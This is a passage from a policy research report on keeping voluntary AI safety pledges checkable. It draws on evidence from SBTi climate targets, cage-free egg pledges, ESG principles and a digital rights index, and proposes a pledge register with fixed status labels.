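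The target must cover the emissions a company produces itself (scope 1), for example by burning fuel, and those from the electricity and heat it buys (scope 2). Under the rules in force in 2026, it must also cover emissions from suppliers, customers and the rest of the value chain (scope 3) if these make up more than 40% of the total.

SBTi's *Target Dashboard* lists commitments and approved targets, and had about 16,000 records in November 2026. For a commitment, SBTi publishes the deadline, the status and the reason for any extension or removal. For a target, it also publishes the full wording, the starting year and the year the target falls due.

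The entry for 2 Sisters Food Group, a British food company, shows how specific these records are. SBTi published the company's commitment in December 2022 and its targets in January 2025. One target is to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% between 2023 and 2030. Hardly any AI safety pledge is that detailed.

The company also promised to end deforestation linked to its main commodities by December 2025. Eleven months after that date, the dashboard still listed the promise with the status "Other" and didn't show whether the company had kept it.

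SBTi requires companies to review approved targets at least every five years. The review compares the target with SBTi's latest criteria (Smith, 2025, *Forging the Next Chapter*). A company could therefore pass while its emissions were far above the path it had promised. For actual progress, SBTi refers readers to companies' annual reports, their websites or their answers to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data.

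Companies pay SBTi Services, a wholly owned subsidiary of the charity that writes the standard, to approve their targets. Kaspereit quotes a master's thesis that mentions the financial strain of the fees. The fees give SBTi a reason to keep companies as customers, but it has still removed the commitments of some very large ones.

### From deleting expired promises to labelling them

Under its *Protocol to manage expired commitments* (2018), SBTi at first deleted companies from the list on its website if they had not submitted a target in time. Extensions were easy to obtain, and from April 2020 nearly every company could get an extra twelve months.

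SBTi replaced this system on 31 January 2023. Companies that miss the deadline now stay on the dashboard with the label "Commitment Removed", according to SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023). SBTi had announced the change in November 2022, giving companies over two months to leave without the label. Kaspereit found that the number of silently removed companies rose from 68 to 79 in February 2023, so few seem to have done so.

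SBTi keeps no public archive of the old lists, so Kaspereit rebuilt them from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive had 3,620 copies of the dashboard page, but 2,241 of them lacked the table of companies, perhaps because the crawler saved the page before the table loaded. In June 2024 SBTi added a test to block automated visitors, and the Internet Archive has been unable to save the dashboard since. Kaspereit began downloading the data every week instead.

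The deletions had distorted research on the companies. A single downloaded copy of the list could omit up to a quarter of the companies that had taken part in some earlier months. Most of the missing companies had failed to set a target, so those still listed looked more reliable than the whole group had been. Kaspereit thinks this survivorship bias may affect about half of the twenty studies he reviewed.

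### The removals of March 2024

The new label became widely known on 7 March 2024, when SBTi published its final report on the Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign. The campaign had recruited 1,045 companies between June 2019 and October 2021. SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 of them that day, according to its *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024). A net-zero commitment is a promise to cut emissions nearly to zero and cancel out the rest by 2050 at the latest.

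edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* lists Microsoft, Unilever, Procter & Gamble, Diageo, Marks & Spencer and innocent Drinks among the companies affected. In Kaspereit's data, companies with a removed commitment had a combined market value of $6.7 trillion by September 2024. That was about 12% of the value of all the listed companies that had ever joined, though their share by number was much smaller.

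SBTi also reported that 84% of the 971 companies it analysed had set a science-based target. The two figures are compatible because a company could have an approved target for 2030 and an expired net-zero commitment for 2050. About 60% of the 239 companies with expired commitments were in that position. A journalist could accurately have reported either that 84% of the companies had set a target or that a quarter had lost their net-zero commitment.

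Microsoft made this distinction in its reply, *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024). It said that the removal did not affect its 2030 climate goals, which it had not changed, and that it still had an approved near-term target. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought Microsoft had given up on climate change, but it doesn't explain why the company hadn't got a net-zero target approved in time.

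About half of the companies that answered SBTi's survey said scope 3 was too much of a challenge, since it depends on suppliers and customers they don't control. edie's *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science-based net-zero targets?* describes a further reason for companies that rely on farming or forestry. Many of them had already been in the campaign for over two years when SBTi published its guidance for those sectors in September 2022, which makes their deadline hard to defend.

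The label does not by itself show whether a company ran out of time or changed its mind, but SBTi publishes the reason in a separate field. Researchers at Georgia Tech counted 531 commitments that ended after January 2023. Of these, 497 had expired, and companies had withdrawn only 16. Four large banks, including HSBC and BNP Paribas, did withdraw in 2023, and press reports said they objected to targets that would stop them financing fossil fuels.

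A company can also seek validation from a scheme other than SBTi. The French retailer Carrefour said it had done so, but Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice* noted that Carrefour's net-zero commitment left out supply-chain emissions and that SBTi might not have approved it.

The register kept growing despite the public removals. SBTi (2024) reported in its annual accounts that more than 6,900 organizations had set targets by the end of 2024, and by June 2026 the number was over 11,000. The label may still have kept some companies away.

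### What happened to the targets for 2020

SBTi's labels show whether a company set a target, not whether it met it. The best evidence on that is *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025), which covers targets that ended in 2020, whether or not SBTi had approved them.

The targets came from companies' answers to CDP's annual questionnaire. To qualify, a target had to run for more than three years and cover over 80% of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

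Jiang and colleagues counted a target as achieved if the company's last report on it gave progress of 100% or said it had been met. They counted it as failed if the company reported on it in 2021 and had fallen short, and as "disappeared" if the company last reported on it before 2021 and it was still unmet. They left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so every company with a disappeared target was still filling in the questionnaire but no longer mentioned that target.

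| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Got press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 721 companies that did not go silent, 88 (12%) failed. Jiang and colleagues could also work out the result for silent companies that had promised to cut their total emissions by a set amount and still disclosed those emissions. They found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed the target. If the same was true of all 320 silent companies, about 202 more companies failed, and the overall failure rate rises from 12% to 28%.

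Some companies had a better reason to drop a target, because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. Finnair, for example, stopped mentioning its 2020 target and set two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Even a stricter new target can spare a company from announcing that it missed the old one. The pandemic explains little of the silence, because only 15% of the companies that went silent did so in 2020.

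The study probably understates how many targets vanished. It counted a company as "disappeared" only if the company had no achieved or failed target, so it counted one that met its first target and quietly dropped its second as having achieved its goals. The companies also reported their own progress. Jiang and colleagues found that companies claiming success had cut their emissions more than those admitting failure, but this can't rule out errors in individual reports.

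### Hardly anyone noticed

Most of the companies that failed did not say so plainly. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 used a word like "failed" or "missed".

The press covered three of the 88 failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Journalists therefore seem to have relied on companies to disclose their failures, so a company that admitted failure risked more bad publicity than one that said nothing.

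The researchers found that companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in share price or trading in the days around the news, and no significant fall in media sentiment or environmental ratings afterwards. Their shareholders did not file noticeably more environmental proposals either. With only 88 such companies, the study could have failed to detect a small penalty. In one comparison, companies that had missed unambitious targets did have lower environmental scores from the rating firm MSCI.

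Two of the three companies in the news may have suffered more. In the roughly two weeks around the articles, the share prices of Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell about 6% and 4% relative to what the researchers expected, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two share prices can easily fall for unrelated reasons, so this is only weak evidence that publicity matters.

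Companies' environmental ratings and long-term media sentiment improved significantly after they announced their 2020 targets. The press covered 89 companies' announcements and 51 companies' results. Jiang and colleagues call this an opportunity for a "free lunch", since companies could benefit from announcing a target and lose nothing by missing it.

Targets disappeared more often in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information. The researchers suggest this may be because companies under more pressure found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. If they are right, AI laws that penalize broken promises could also lead companies to drop their promises.

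### Are companies with approved targets on track?

Studies of companies on SBTi's list mostly cover targets that are not yet due. Giesekam and colleagues (2021) started from the June 2020 list. According to Kaspereit's summary, they found that most targets were on track or already met, but that just under half of the companies were behind on at least one. Both can be true because companies have several targets. For example, if ten companies have three targets each and five of those companies are each behind on one, 25 of the 30 targets are still on track.

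The 2020 results were probably somewhat worse than they appeared, because companies that had failed to set a target were no longer on that list. Bolay and colleagues (2024) found that companies with more ambitious targets generally made less progress, except where SBTi had approved the target. Approval may have helped, or companies may have sought it only when they were confident of meeting their targets.

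*Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and warns that many of these targets are at risk. Most corporate targets fall due in 2030 or later, so it is too early to say how many companies will meet them.

### How certificates can flatter the numbers

Even a company that reports meeting its target may have cut its emissions by much less than it appears to have. Renewable energy certificates are one cause, according to Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues' 2022 paper *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, which Jiang and colleagues cite.

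A renewable energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity from a source such as a wind farm. The wind farm's owner can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A company that buys it may count one MWh of its own consumption as emission-free, even though its offices and factories still run on the same mix of grid power.

Suppose a company emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fuel and uses 100,000 MWh of electricity. If the grid emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the electricity adds 40,000 tonnes. Five years later the company has cut its electricity use by 10%, to 90,000 MWh, and changed nothing else. It then buys certificates for half that electricity.

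| | Fuel (tonnes) | Electricity (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | – |
| Five years later, at the grid's average | 10,000 | 36,000 | 46,000 | −8% |
| Five years later, with certificates | 10,000 | 18,000 | 28,000 | −44% |

The company's emissions have fallen by only 8% if the certificates are excluded, but counting them means it has beaten a target of 42%, a common figure on SBTi's dashboard.

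Whether the other 18,000 tonnes are a real saving depends on what the purchase changed. If the money led someone to build a new wind farm that replaced power from coal or gas, total emissions may have fallen by about that much or more. If the wind farm already existed and would have run anyway, the purchase only changed who gets the credit, so the company's reported emissions fall while power stations burn as much fuel as before.

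SBTi has tightened the rules in its new standard. *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026) says that companies generally have to buy low-carbon electricity from the region where they use power, and that the plants can be no more than 15 years old. A company may say it has reduced its emissions only if its physical emissions have fallen, and it must report other measures separately. Under these rules, the company in the example could probably claim the 8% but not the 44%.

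Certificates can still count towards a target. According to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, companies may even buy certificates from other grids if structural barriers prevent them from buying locally.

### Checking results from 2027

SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) is its first serious attempt to find out what happened to the targets it approved. Companies can use the standard from February 2027. It requires them to report progress every year, submit a final assessment when a target ends, and agree to let SBTi publish the results on its dashboard.

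A company whose target ends in December 2031 has until December 2032 to complete the assessment, and the results could appear as late as June 2033. Companies can also keep using the old standard for new targets until the end of January 2028.

Larger companies must have an outside party check the data behind the final assessment. This matters because neither SBTi nor the bodies that validate targets will verify the emissions data themselves (SBTi, *Standard & system overview*, 2026). They assume that a company's numbers are right and check whether it has followed the rules.

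A company that misses its target won't necessarily lose its place with SBTi, which now treats targets as promises of "best efforts". Companies that can show they used the means within their control and tried to overcome the obstacles may set a new target. SBTi plans to require some minimum progress but has left the amount to a later manual.

A good argument for this approach is that a company can't decarbonize a national grid by itself, and a register that removed every company that fell short would lose the ones with the hardest problems. But "best efforts" is much harder to judge than a percentage. SBTi has also extended the principle to companies that already have targets, so a 2021 promise to cut emissions by a fixed amount is now somewhat softer, even though its wording is the same.

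The new standard also gives companies more ways to write a target. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that similar companies could set targets that outsiders would find hard to compare. Some companies might leave out the emissions from customers using their products, which for a carmaker would be most of the total.

Thousands of existing targets fall due in 2030, and it isn't yet clear how SBTi will handle them. In *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here*, SBTi promised a policy by the end of 2026 that would make the final assessment "accessible" to all companies in the system. "Accessible" could mean that the assessment will be compulsory or merely available.

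SBTi has also revised its labels. *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (Frerichs, 2026) announced new statuses for 24 September 2026. In July 2025, Smith described a first version of the plan with separate groups for "Previous Commitment" and "Previous Targets". The later version has three main groups, for companies with validated targets, a commitment or a removed commitment, and doesn't mention one for previous targets. A company that lets an approved target lapse may therefore be harder to spot than under the original plan, unless one of the more detailed statuses covers lapsed targets.

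### What carries over to AI pledges

The simplest practice for an AI tracker to borrow from SBTi is to give each commitment an expiry date and label those that lapse. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework are still on the official list beside those that met it. Under SBTi's rule, each would have been labelled "removed" within weeks, and could have replaced the label by publishing a framework. SBTi's experience also suggests using different labels for companies that are late, have withdrawn or have replaced their promise with another.

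A tracker should also keep every pledge on its list after the company stops talking about it. Studying only the AI promises still on companies' websites would repeat the mistake Kaspereit found in climate research and make companies look more reliable than they are.

The 2020 targets show the value of asking for a final result on a fixed day. Jiang and colleagues suggest announcement dates like those for company earnings, so that journalists know when to look. OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, for example, runs until July 2027. A tracker could set the date now, ask OpenAI on that day what share it used, and publish "no result reported" if it gets no answer. That label would have been correct for 320 companies in the climate study, more than three times the number that admitted failure.

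The methods for measuring progress carry over much less well, because safety has no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a bakery warms the planet as much as a tonne from an airline, so researchers can add up emissions and compare them over time. Nobody can add a red-teaming exercise to an insider threat programme, or say that a company is 20% safer than it was in 2023. Test scores come closest to a common unit, but companies use different tests and replace them when models get too good at them.

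The common unit also let Jiang and colleagues judge promises that companies had abandoned, because the companies went on publishing their emissions. If an AI company stops mentioning a promise to test for sabotage, there is usually no annual figure from which an outsider could work out whether the company kept it.

Even a common unit doesn't prevent disputes over what counts, as the certificates and OpenAI's computing pledge both show.

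Expiry dates don't suit every AI pledge either. A promise to hold back a model that crosses a danger threshold has no due date, so whoever tracks it could only ask about it at regular intervals. Promises to publish a specific document by a set date are much easier to track because they need no unit of measurement. SBTi's "Commitment Removed" label works for the same reason, since it records only whether a company got a target approved in time.

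## Does public monitoring change what companies do?

Public monitoring seems to get companies to disclose more, but there is much less evidence that it changes how they behave. The most hopeful example is food companies, which have kept most of their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens while campaigners publicly tracked who had done so. Even there, new laws may explain part of the change. Most research on corporate pledges looks at what happens after a company signs, which doesn't show whether monitoring made a difference.

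### Three claims that need different comparisons

People who say voluntary pledges work could mean that better-behaved companies make pledges, that pledging improves a company's behavior, or that monitoring improves it. Any of these could be true without the others.

Suppose researchers record how often AI companies let outsiders test a new model before release, then compare the year before a set of pledges with the year after.

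| Companies | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Pledge that nobody tracks | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| Pledge with a public tracker | 80% | 92% | +12 points |

The untracked pledgers were 30 points ahead of the companies without a pledge in both years. Someone who saw only the second year might credit the pledge for that gap, but both groups improved by five points, so the pledge added nothing. To see whether the tracker helped, you have to compare the two groups that pledged. The tracked companies improved by seven points more than the untracked ones.

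This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This assumption often fails for pledges. A company that has already decided to hire outside testers next year has a good reason to promise it this year, since keeping the promise requires nothing extra. The hiring would then be wrongly counted as an effect of the pledge.

Laws also make it harder to tell whether a voluntary pledge had any effect. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) describes two otherwise identical companies, one that pays a carbon price and one that has set itself an emissions target. If both cut their emissions by the same amount, a researcher who ignored the carbon price would conclude that the target had no effect, and one who ignored the target would conclude that the carbon price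 had none. Anyone studying AI pledges made since January 2026 will have to separate their effects from those of California's SB 53.

### Companies that promised to cut emissions

The best data come from climate pledges, because researchers can compare emissions before and after the companies sign. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) studied 17,385 listed companies between 2011 and 2019, including 1,957 that had declared a commitment to CDP and 455 that had joined SBTi.

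Companies with CDP commitments had higher emissions than the rest, but they also tended to be larger. After adjusting for size, industry and other characteristics, Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with lower direct emissions than others in their industry were more likely to commit. Bolton and Kacperczyk also compared each company with itself over time, and found that when a company's direct emissions rose by one standard deviation, it became about 25% less likely to commit.

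Bolton and Kacperczyk tested whether the pledge itself helped by matching each committed company with an uncommitted one in the same industry and of similar market value. The committed companies cut their direct emissions more in the first year. Over three years the effect was very weak and, if anything, the committed companies cut slightly less. You would expect a short-lived effect if companies tend to commit when a cut is already under way, though it could also mean that managers lose interest.

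They also found that companies tended to measure their targets from a year of unusually high emissions. If a company usually emits 100,000 tonnes a year but measures its target from a year when it emitted 120,000, it can report a 17% cut as soon as its emissions return to normal.

In the version published in 2025, Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that companies reduce their emissions after committing, but that the effect on total corporate emissions has been small. Companies that were already willing to change made the pledges, while those that most needed to change were more resistant.

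Aldy and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, following 257 US industrial plants belonging to 35 companies from 2011 to 2023. After a company adopted a target, emissions at its plants fell by about 0.2% relative to other plants. The margin of error ranges from roughly a 7% fall to a 7% rise, so a modest benefit is still possible. The study covers only plants that kept operating, so it would miss a company that met its target by closing its dirtiest plant. Aldy and colleagues present the estimate as preliminary, not as the causal effect of targets.

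Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Corporate Green Pledges*. They used language models, with human checks, to find and date American companies' pledges in news articles. The pledging companies were larger and more polluting than others, even within their industries. Their share prices rose when they announced the pledges, and their emissions later fell by a sizable amount.

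The two sets of results may differ because journalists report only some pledges, possibly the more serious ones. A fall in emissions after a pledge also doesn't show that the pledge caused it. But the study is a good reason not to assume that climate pledges are empty, or that only the cleanest companies make them.

### Signing a set of principles

Broad principles have a worse record than emissions targets. Fund managers who sign the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006, commit to considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) compared American mutual funds before and after their managers signed.

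ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020) reports that an early version of the study found inflows of 4.3% per quarter over the six quarters after signing, which would increase a fund's original size by about 25%. But the funds' average ESG scores didn't improve, and Kim and Yoon found no sign that managers had bought shares in companies with better scores or sold shares in those with worse ones.

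One could object that ESG scores are a poor measure of responsible investment. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six rating firms and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores for the same companies. More than half of the disagreement arose because the firms measured the same thing differently. For example, one firm might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. A manager could therefore raise a fund's score with one firm but not with another.

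Kim and Yoon's result rests on more than the scores, though. In the published version, *Analyzing Active Fund Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, they also looked at how funds screened companies, engaged with them and voted on shareholder proposals, and again found no meaningful follow-through.

The result may not apply outside the United States. Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) found that signatories elsewhere had better ESG scores than investors who hadn't signed, while American signatories had similar scores at best. The better scores could mean that signing helped or that investors who were already more responsible were more likely to sign.

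A second American example is the Business Roundtable, an association that includes many of the country's largest companies. In a 2019 statement, it said that a corporation's purpose is to deliver value to workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, found no evidence that the signatories behaved this way before or after signing.

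Companies that signed this pledge broke environmental and labour laws more often than comparable companies. Altiorem's *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, a summary of the research, adds that they had higher carbon emissions and relied more on government subsidies. The signatories therefore don't seem to have been the better companies.

Neither the principles nor the statement gave outsiders much to check. In a summary of their research, Kim and Yoon (2020) recommend that investors more closely monitor the fund managers they hire. That seems sensible, but their study didn't test whether closer monitoring would help, because it didn't compare funds that investors watched closely with funds they ignored.

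### An index that companies tried to do well on

The Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression, offers more direct evidence about monitoring. The US State Department, which helped fund the project, required an evaluation, and in 2018 an evaluator examined the project's internal documents and interviewed companies and civil society groups.

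Fifteen of the 22 companies in the index had discussed their preliminary results with the project. Eight of the twelve company representatives the evaluator interviewed said they had changed their public disclosures in ways the index recommended. This is fairly good evidence of an effect, because the companies themselves named the index as a reason. But companies that agreed to an interview probably cared more about their scores than those that didn't.

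The project's own figures are less convincing. Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018) reports that 17 of the 22 companies improved in at least one area. With 35 indicators, that is easy to achieve. If each company had just a 5% chance of improving on each indicator, independently of the others, about 18 of the 22 would improve on at least one. Rebecca MacKinnon, then the project's director, told DW Akademie that many of the changes were a direct response to the previous year's evaluation. She was well placed to know, but she had an interest in the project's success.

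Companies seem to have responded even though campaigners made little use of the data. The evaluator interviewed representatives of 14 civil society groups, and only five used or expected to use the index as evidence of corporate misconduct. Several others knew about it and thought it was relevant but had barely looked at the data. Each edition contained more than 10,000 scores, and the groups wanted someone to pick out the important ones. Direct contact with the companies before the results came out may have mattered more than publicity afterwards.

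The index scores what companies disclose, so the changes were to their disclosures. A company could raise its score by explaining clearly how it gives user data to governments, while still giving them just as much. Scorecards for AI companies have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies should report what they did differently because of the White House commitments. Outsiders would find such claims hard to verify, but even an honest admission that nothing changed would be useful.

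The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), the project's first evaluation of the largest technology platforms in three years, describes companies as stagnating, and in some cases "retreating from transparency entirely". Many other things changed during those three years, including the rapid growth of generative AI, so the gap in evaluations may not be the cause.

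### Cage-free eggs

Cage-free egg pledges have changed the eggs companies buy as well as what companies publish. Thousands of food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, usually by a stated year. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, asks whether they have kept their promises and publishes the answers. Its annual report divides companies with worldwide pledges into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs", according to The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025).

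By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of their cage-free egg pledges due in 2024 or earlier, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge*. The count covered 1,147 companies (Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*), so roughly 90 were still behind. By comparison, 61% of the companies in the climate study reported meeting their 2020 emissions targets.

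The 92% includes companies that fulfilled their pledges late, so it doesn't show how many were on time. According to a comment on *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023 or earlier*, which announced the previous year's result, the figure for pledges due by 2023 later rose from 89% to 93%. This may count in favour of monitoring, because campaigners kept asking after the deadline and some companies still fulfilled their pledges.

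The fulfilment rate doesn't measure how many hens benefited either. A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2024 or earlier had been fulfilled* suggested counting hens or eggs as well as companies. Suppose 92 small companies each buy eggs from 1,000 hens and keep their promise, while eight large ones each buy from 50,000 and break it. Then 92% of the companies have kept their promise, but only 19% of the hens are out of cages.

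Some companies also keep their promise partly through credits. Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, reported in 2026 that it had gone fully cage-free worldwide. In Asia, only 62% of its cage-free claim was met with physical supply, and the company also used egg credits (Open Wing Alliance, 2026). These credits raise the same question as renewable energy certificates, though the alliance does at least report how much of the supply was physical.

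The people who compile the count also run the campaigns. The Humane League, which founded the coalition, campaigns for cage-free pledges and raises money from donors. A high fulfilment rate suggests that its campaigns work, so the group has a reason to accept companies' claims that they have kept their pledges. It also has a reason to be strict, because it needs companies to believe that it will notice if they haven't. An independent audit of even fifty entries would show which incentive matters more.

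The biggest difficulty is that governments were acting at the same time. The European Union banned the most restrictive cages in 2012, and ten American states have restricted caged production or sales, as Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) reports that 48% of American laying hens are now cage-free, up from 10% a decade earlier. Pledges, campaigns and laws could each have produced part of that rise. To separate their effects, researchers could study places without such laws and compare companies that campaigners targeted with similar ones they didn't.

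The pledges due in 2025 are a harder test. The Humane League (2026) says there were hundreds of them, many from large food manufacturers. The Open Wing Alliance counts more than 2,750 companies with pledges in total, so the 92% figure covers fewer than half of those companies.

Even so, public counting probably helped. The campaigners had a fixed date, a clear question and a list of companies to check every year. They could also embarrass brands that sell to the public, and the companies could buy an alternative that was already on the market. Rajgopal told Columbia Business School that when social promises can't be enforced, customer pressure is the best remaining way to hold companies to them. AI companies also have customers, but finding out which chatbot's maker has protected its model weights is much harder than switching to another carton of eggs.

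A clean test of monitoring would track a randomly chosen group of companies and compare them with the rest, but there are too few AI companies for this to work well. Suppose a tracker followed eight of the sixteen Seoul signatories and raised their chance of keeping a promise from 50% to 75%. On average, six of them would keep it, compared with four of the other eight, and chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. Choosing at random among hundreds of individual pledges could give a better answer, though a company that knew someone was checking one promise might take more care with the rest.

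### Could scrutiny lead to fewer promises?

Monitoring could discourage companies from making the pledges that trackers check, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by not making one. Climate targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure, and the document Anthropic wrote for California was thinner than its voluntary policy.

General scrutiny of a company, by contrast, seems to encourage commitments. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies followed by more financial analysts were more likely to make climate commitments. Those with more negative press were more likely to make a commitment through CDP, perhaps to improve their image. Companies were also more likely to commit when more of their industry had already done so. A pledge is an easy response to bad publicity if nobody checks it later, so these results may not apply when the public checks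 whether companies keep their pledges.

Missing a target doesn't always stop a company from setting another, either. The American electricity company Xcel Energy missed its goals for 2012 and 2017, according to Aldy and colleagues, who used emissions data from individual power plants rather than relying on the company's account. Xcel then promised an 80% cut in emissions by 2030. SBTi's register also kept growing after SBTi began labelling companies that had missed its deadline.

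Companies often soften their emissions targets. In Aldy and colleagues' database of about 3,000 American companies, 83% of those with an emissions target had revised one before it fell due. About 42% of the revisions made the target less ambitious and 15% more ambitious. Scrutiny may explain only a small part of this, since companies also blame slow technological progress and changes in government policy.

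Whether it matters that companies promise less depends on which promises they no longer make. Some vague pledges do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. The fund managers who signed the investment principles attracted money from people who presumably wanted responsible funds and didn't get them. In the 1990s, the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for American utilities, argued that its members' voluntary emission goals made regulation unnecessary. If AI companies made fewer promises of this kind, the public would lose little and might get a more accurate picture of what the companies are doing.

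Losing a precise promise is worse than losing a vague one. Before companies published safety frameworks, outsiders had no stated danger levels to compare with test results, and even a framework that a company later weakens leaves a record of what it once thought was necessary. Strict tracking could put precise promises at the most risk, because outsiders can show when a company has broken them. xAI's limit on how often a model may lie led within weeks to an embarrassing accusation that a promise to "value honesty" probably would not have prompted.

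Companies can also set targets that look precise but carry conditions that would excuse missing them. Constellation Energy promises carbon-free electricity by 2040, "subject to policy support and technology advancements". If it misses the date, it can almost certainly blame a lack of policy support or slow technological progress.

A tracker that counts only broken promises gives companies an incentive to word their promises vaguely. It could reduce that incentive by listing pledges that nobody can check as a separate failing, and by giving credit to a company that sets a clear target, misses it and explains why. Companies could still choose to promise nothing.

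## What would keep AI safety pledges checkable for years?

AI safety pledges would stay checkable if someone recorded each one as soon as a company made it, stored copies that nobody could quietly change, and still had the money to check the pledge when it fell due. The technology for storing copies mostly exists, and much of it is free. Settling in advance what would count as keeping a pledge is harder, as is finding an organization that will still be doing this work in ten years.

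### What to write down on the first day

A register would hold one entry for each promise by each company. The deadlines that six companies accepted in December 2026 would make thirty entries, since each company has three things to do by 31 December and two by 31 January. One of the thirty might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Copied from the White House's post on X, with a link to saved copies |
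| Speaker | The White House, plus any statement by the company itself |
| Date and place | The day and web address of the post |
| Scope | One company, and the controls it promised in the September accord |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 |
| Evidence that would count | The auditor's name, and confirmation from either side that they have a contract |
| Status | Pending |

According to the headline of Stan's article, the "White House says" the companies will hire auditors. Because this is the White House's account, a company could later say it had agreed to something narrower. The register's maintainers should therefore ask each company for its own statement and save the answer.

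The scope field can prevent misunderstandings that are hard to foresee today. Trump published the September accord under a title that mentions "super intelligence", which Hiscott and Hendrycks explain is his preferred name for AI in general. Someone who reads the title in 2036 could easily think the accord covered only superhuman systems.

After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for writing better ones. First, a commitment should state precisely what its goal is and what evidence would be enough to show success, with the details in an appendix if they would make the main text hard to read. Second, it should target a particular company or part of the industry. The White House did this in 2024 with its commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft promised different things because they run different platforms. Third, the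 public should be able to verify it, for example through regular reports from the company on what it did for each commitment.

Those recommendations are for the people who write pledges, but a register has to work with whatever they wrote. If a pledge is vague, the register's staff could publish their own reading of it and ask the company to object before the deadline. This would make it harder for the company to claim a narrower meaning after someone accuses it of breaking the pledge. It wouldn't always work, though. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 one week after promising not to deploy models that lie too often, so the staff would have had only that week to ask whether the promise covered coding models.

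Companies can help by listing their own pledges. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic listed its commitments and matched them to its actions, which is especially useful when several pledges overlap. But a company can edit its own page and may judge its performance generously. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding people who report flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point for this.

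They also found that companies often retire old documents or bury them several layers deep on their websites. A register should save the evidence as well as the pledge, or a verdict from 2027 may be impossible to check in 2030.

### A fixed list of verdicts

Seven statuses would cover nearly all the cases that have come up so far.

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The deadline is in the future, or there isn't one | OpenAI's promise of computing power, which runs to July 2027 |
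| Met | The evidence named in the entry exists | The OpenAI Foundation's independent director |
| Partly met | Some of that evidence exists | A safety framework without the promised thresholds |
| Missed | The deadline passed and the promised public result did not appear | Mistral AI's safety framework, due in February 2025 |
| Revised | The company changed the pledge before it fell due | OpenAI's 2023 promise of outside audits |
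| Withdrawn | The company said it had dropped the pledge | OpenAI's tracking of persuasion as a severe risk |
| Cannot be determined | The evidence would be private | Most companies' programmes for detecting insider threats |

Readers can see when a company misses a deadline to publish a document, but they can't tell from a company's silence whether it has kept a promise to guard its model weights.

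Each entry should keep all its past statuses with their dates. A framework that came out six months late would show "missed" in February and "met" in August, so the list needs no separate label for lateness. A promise to hold back a dangerous model would stay "pending", with the date someone last checked it.

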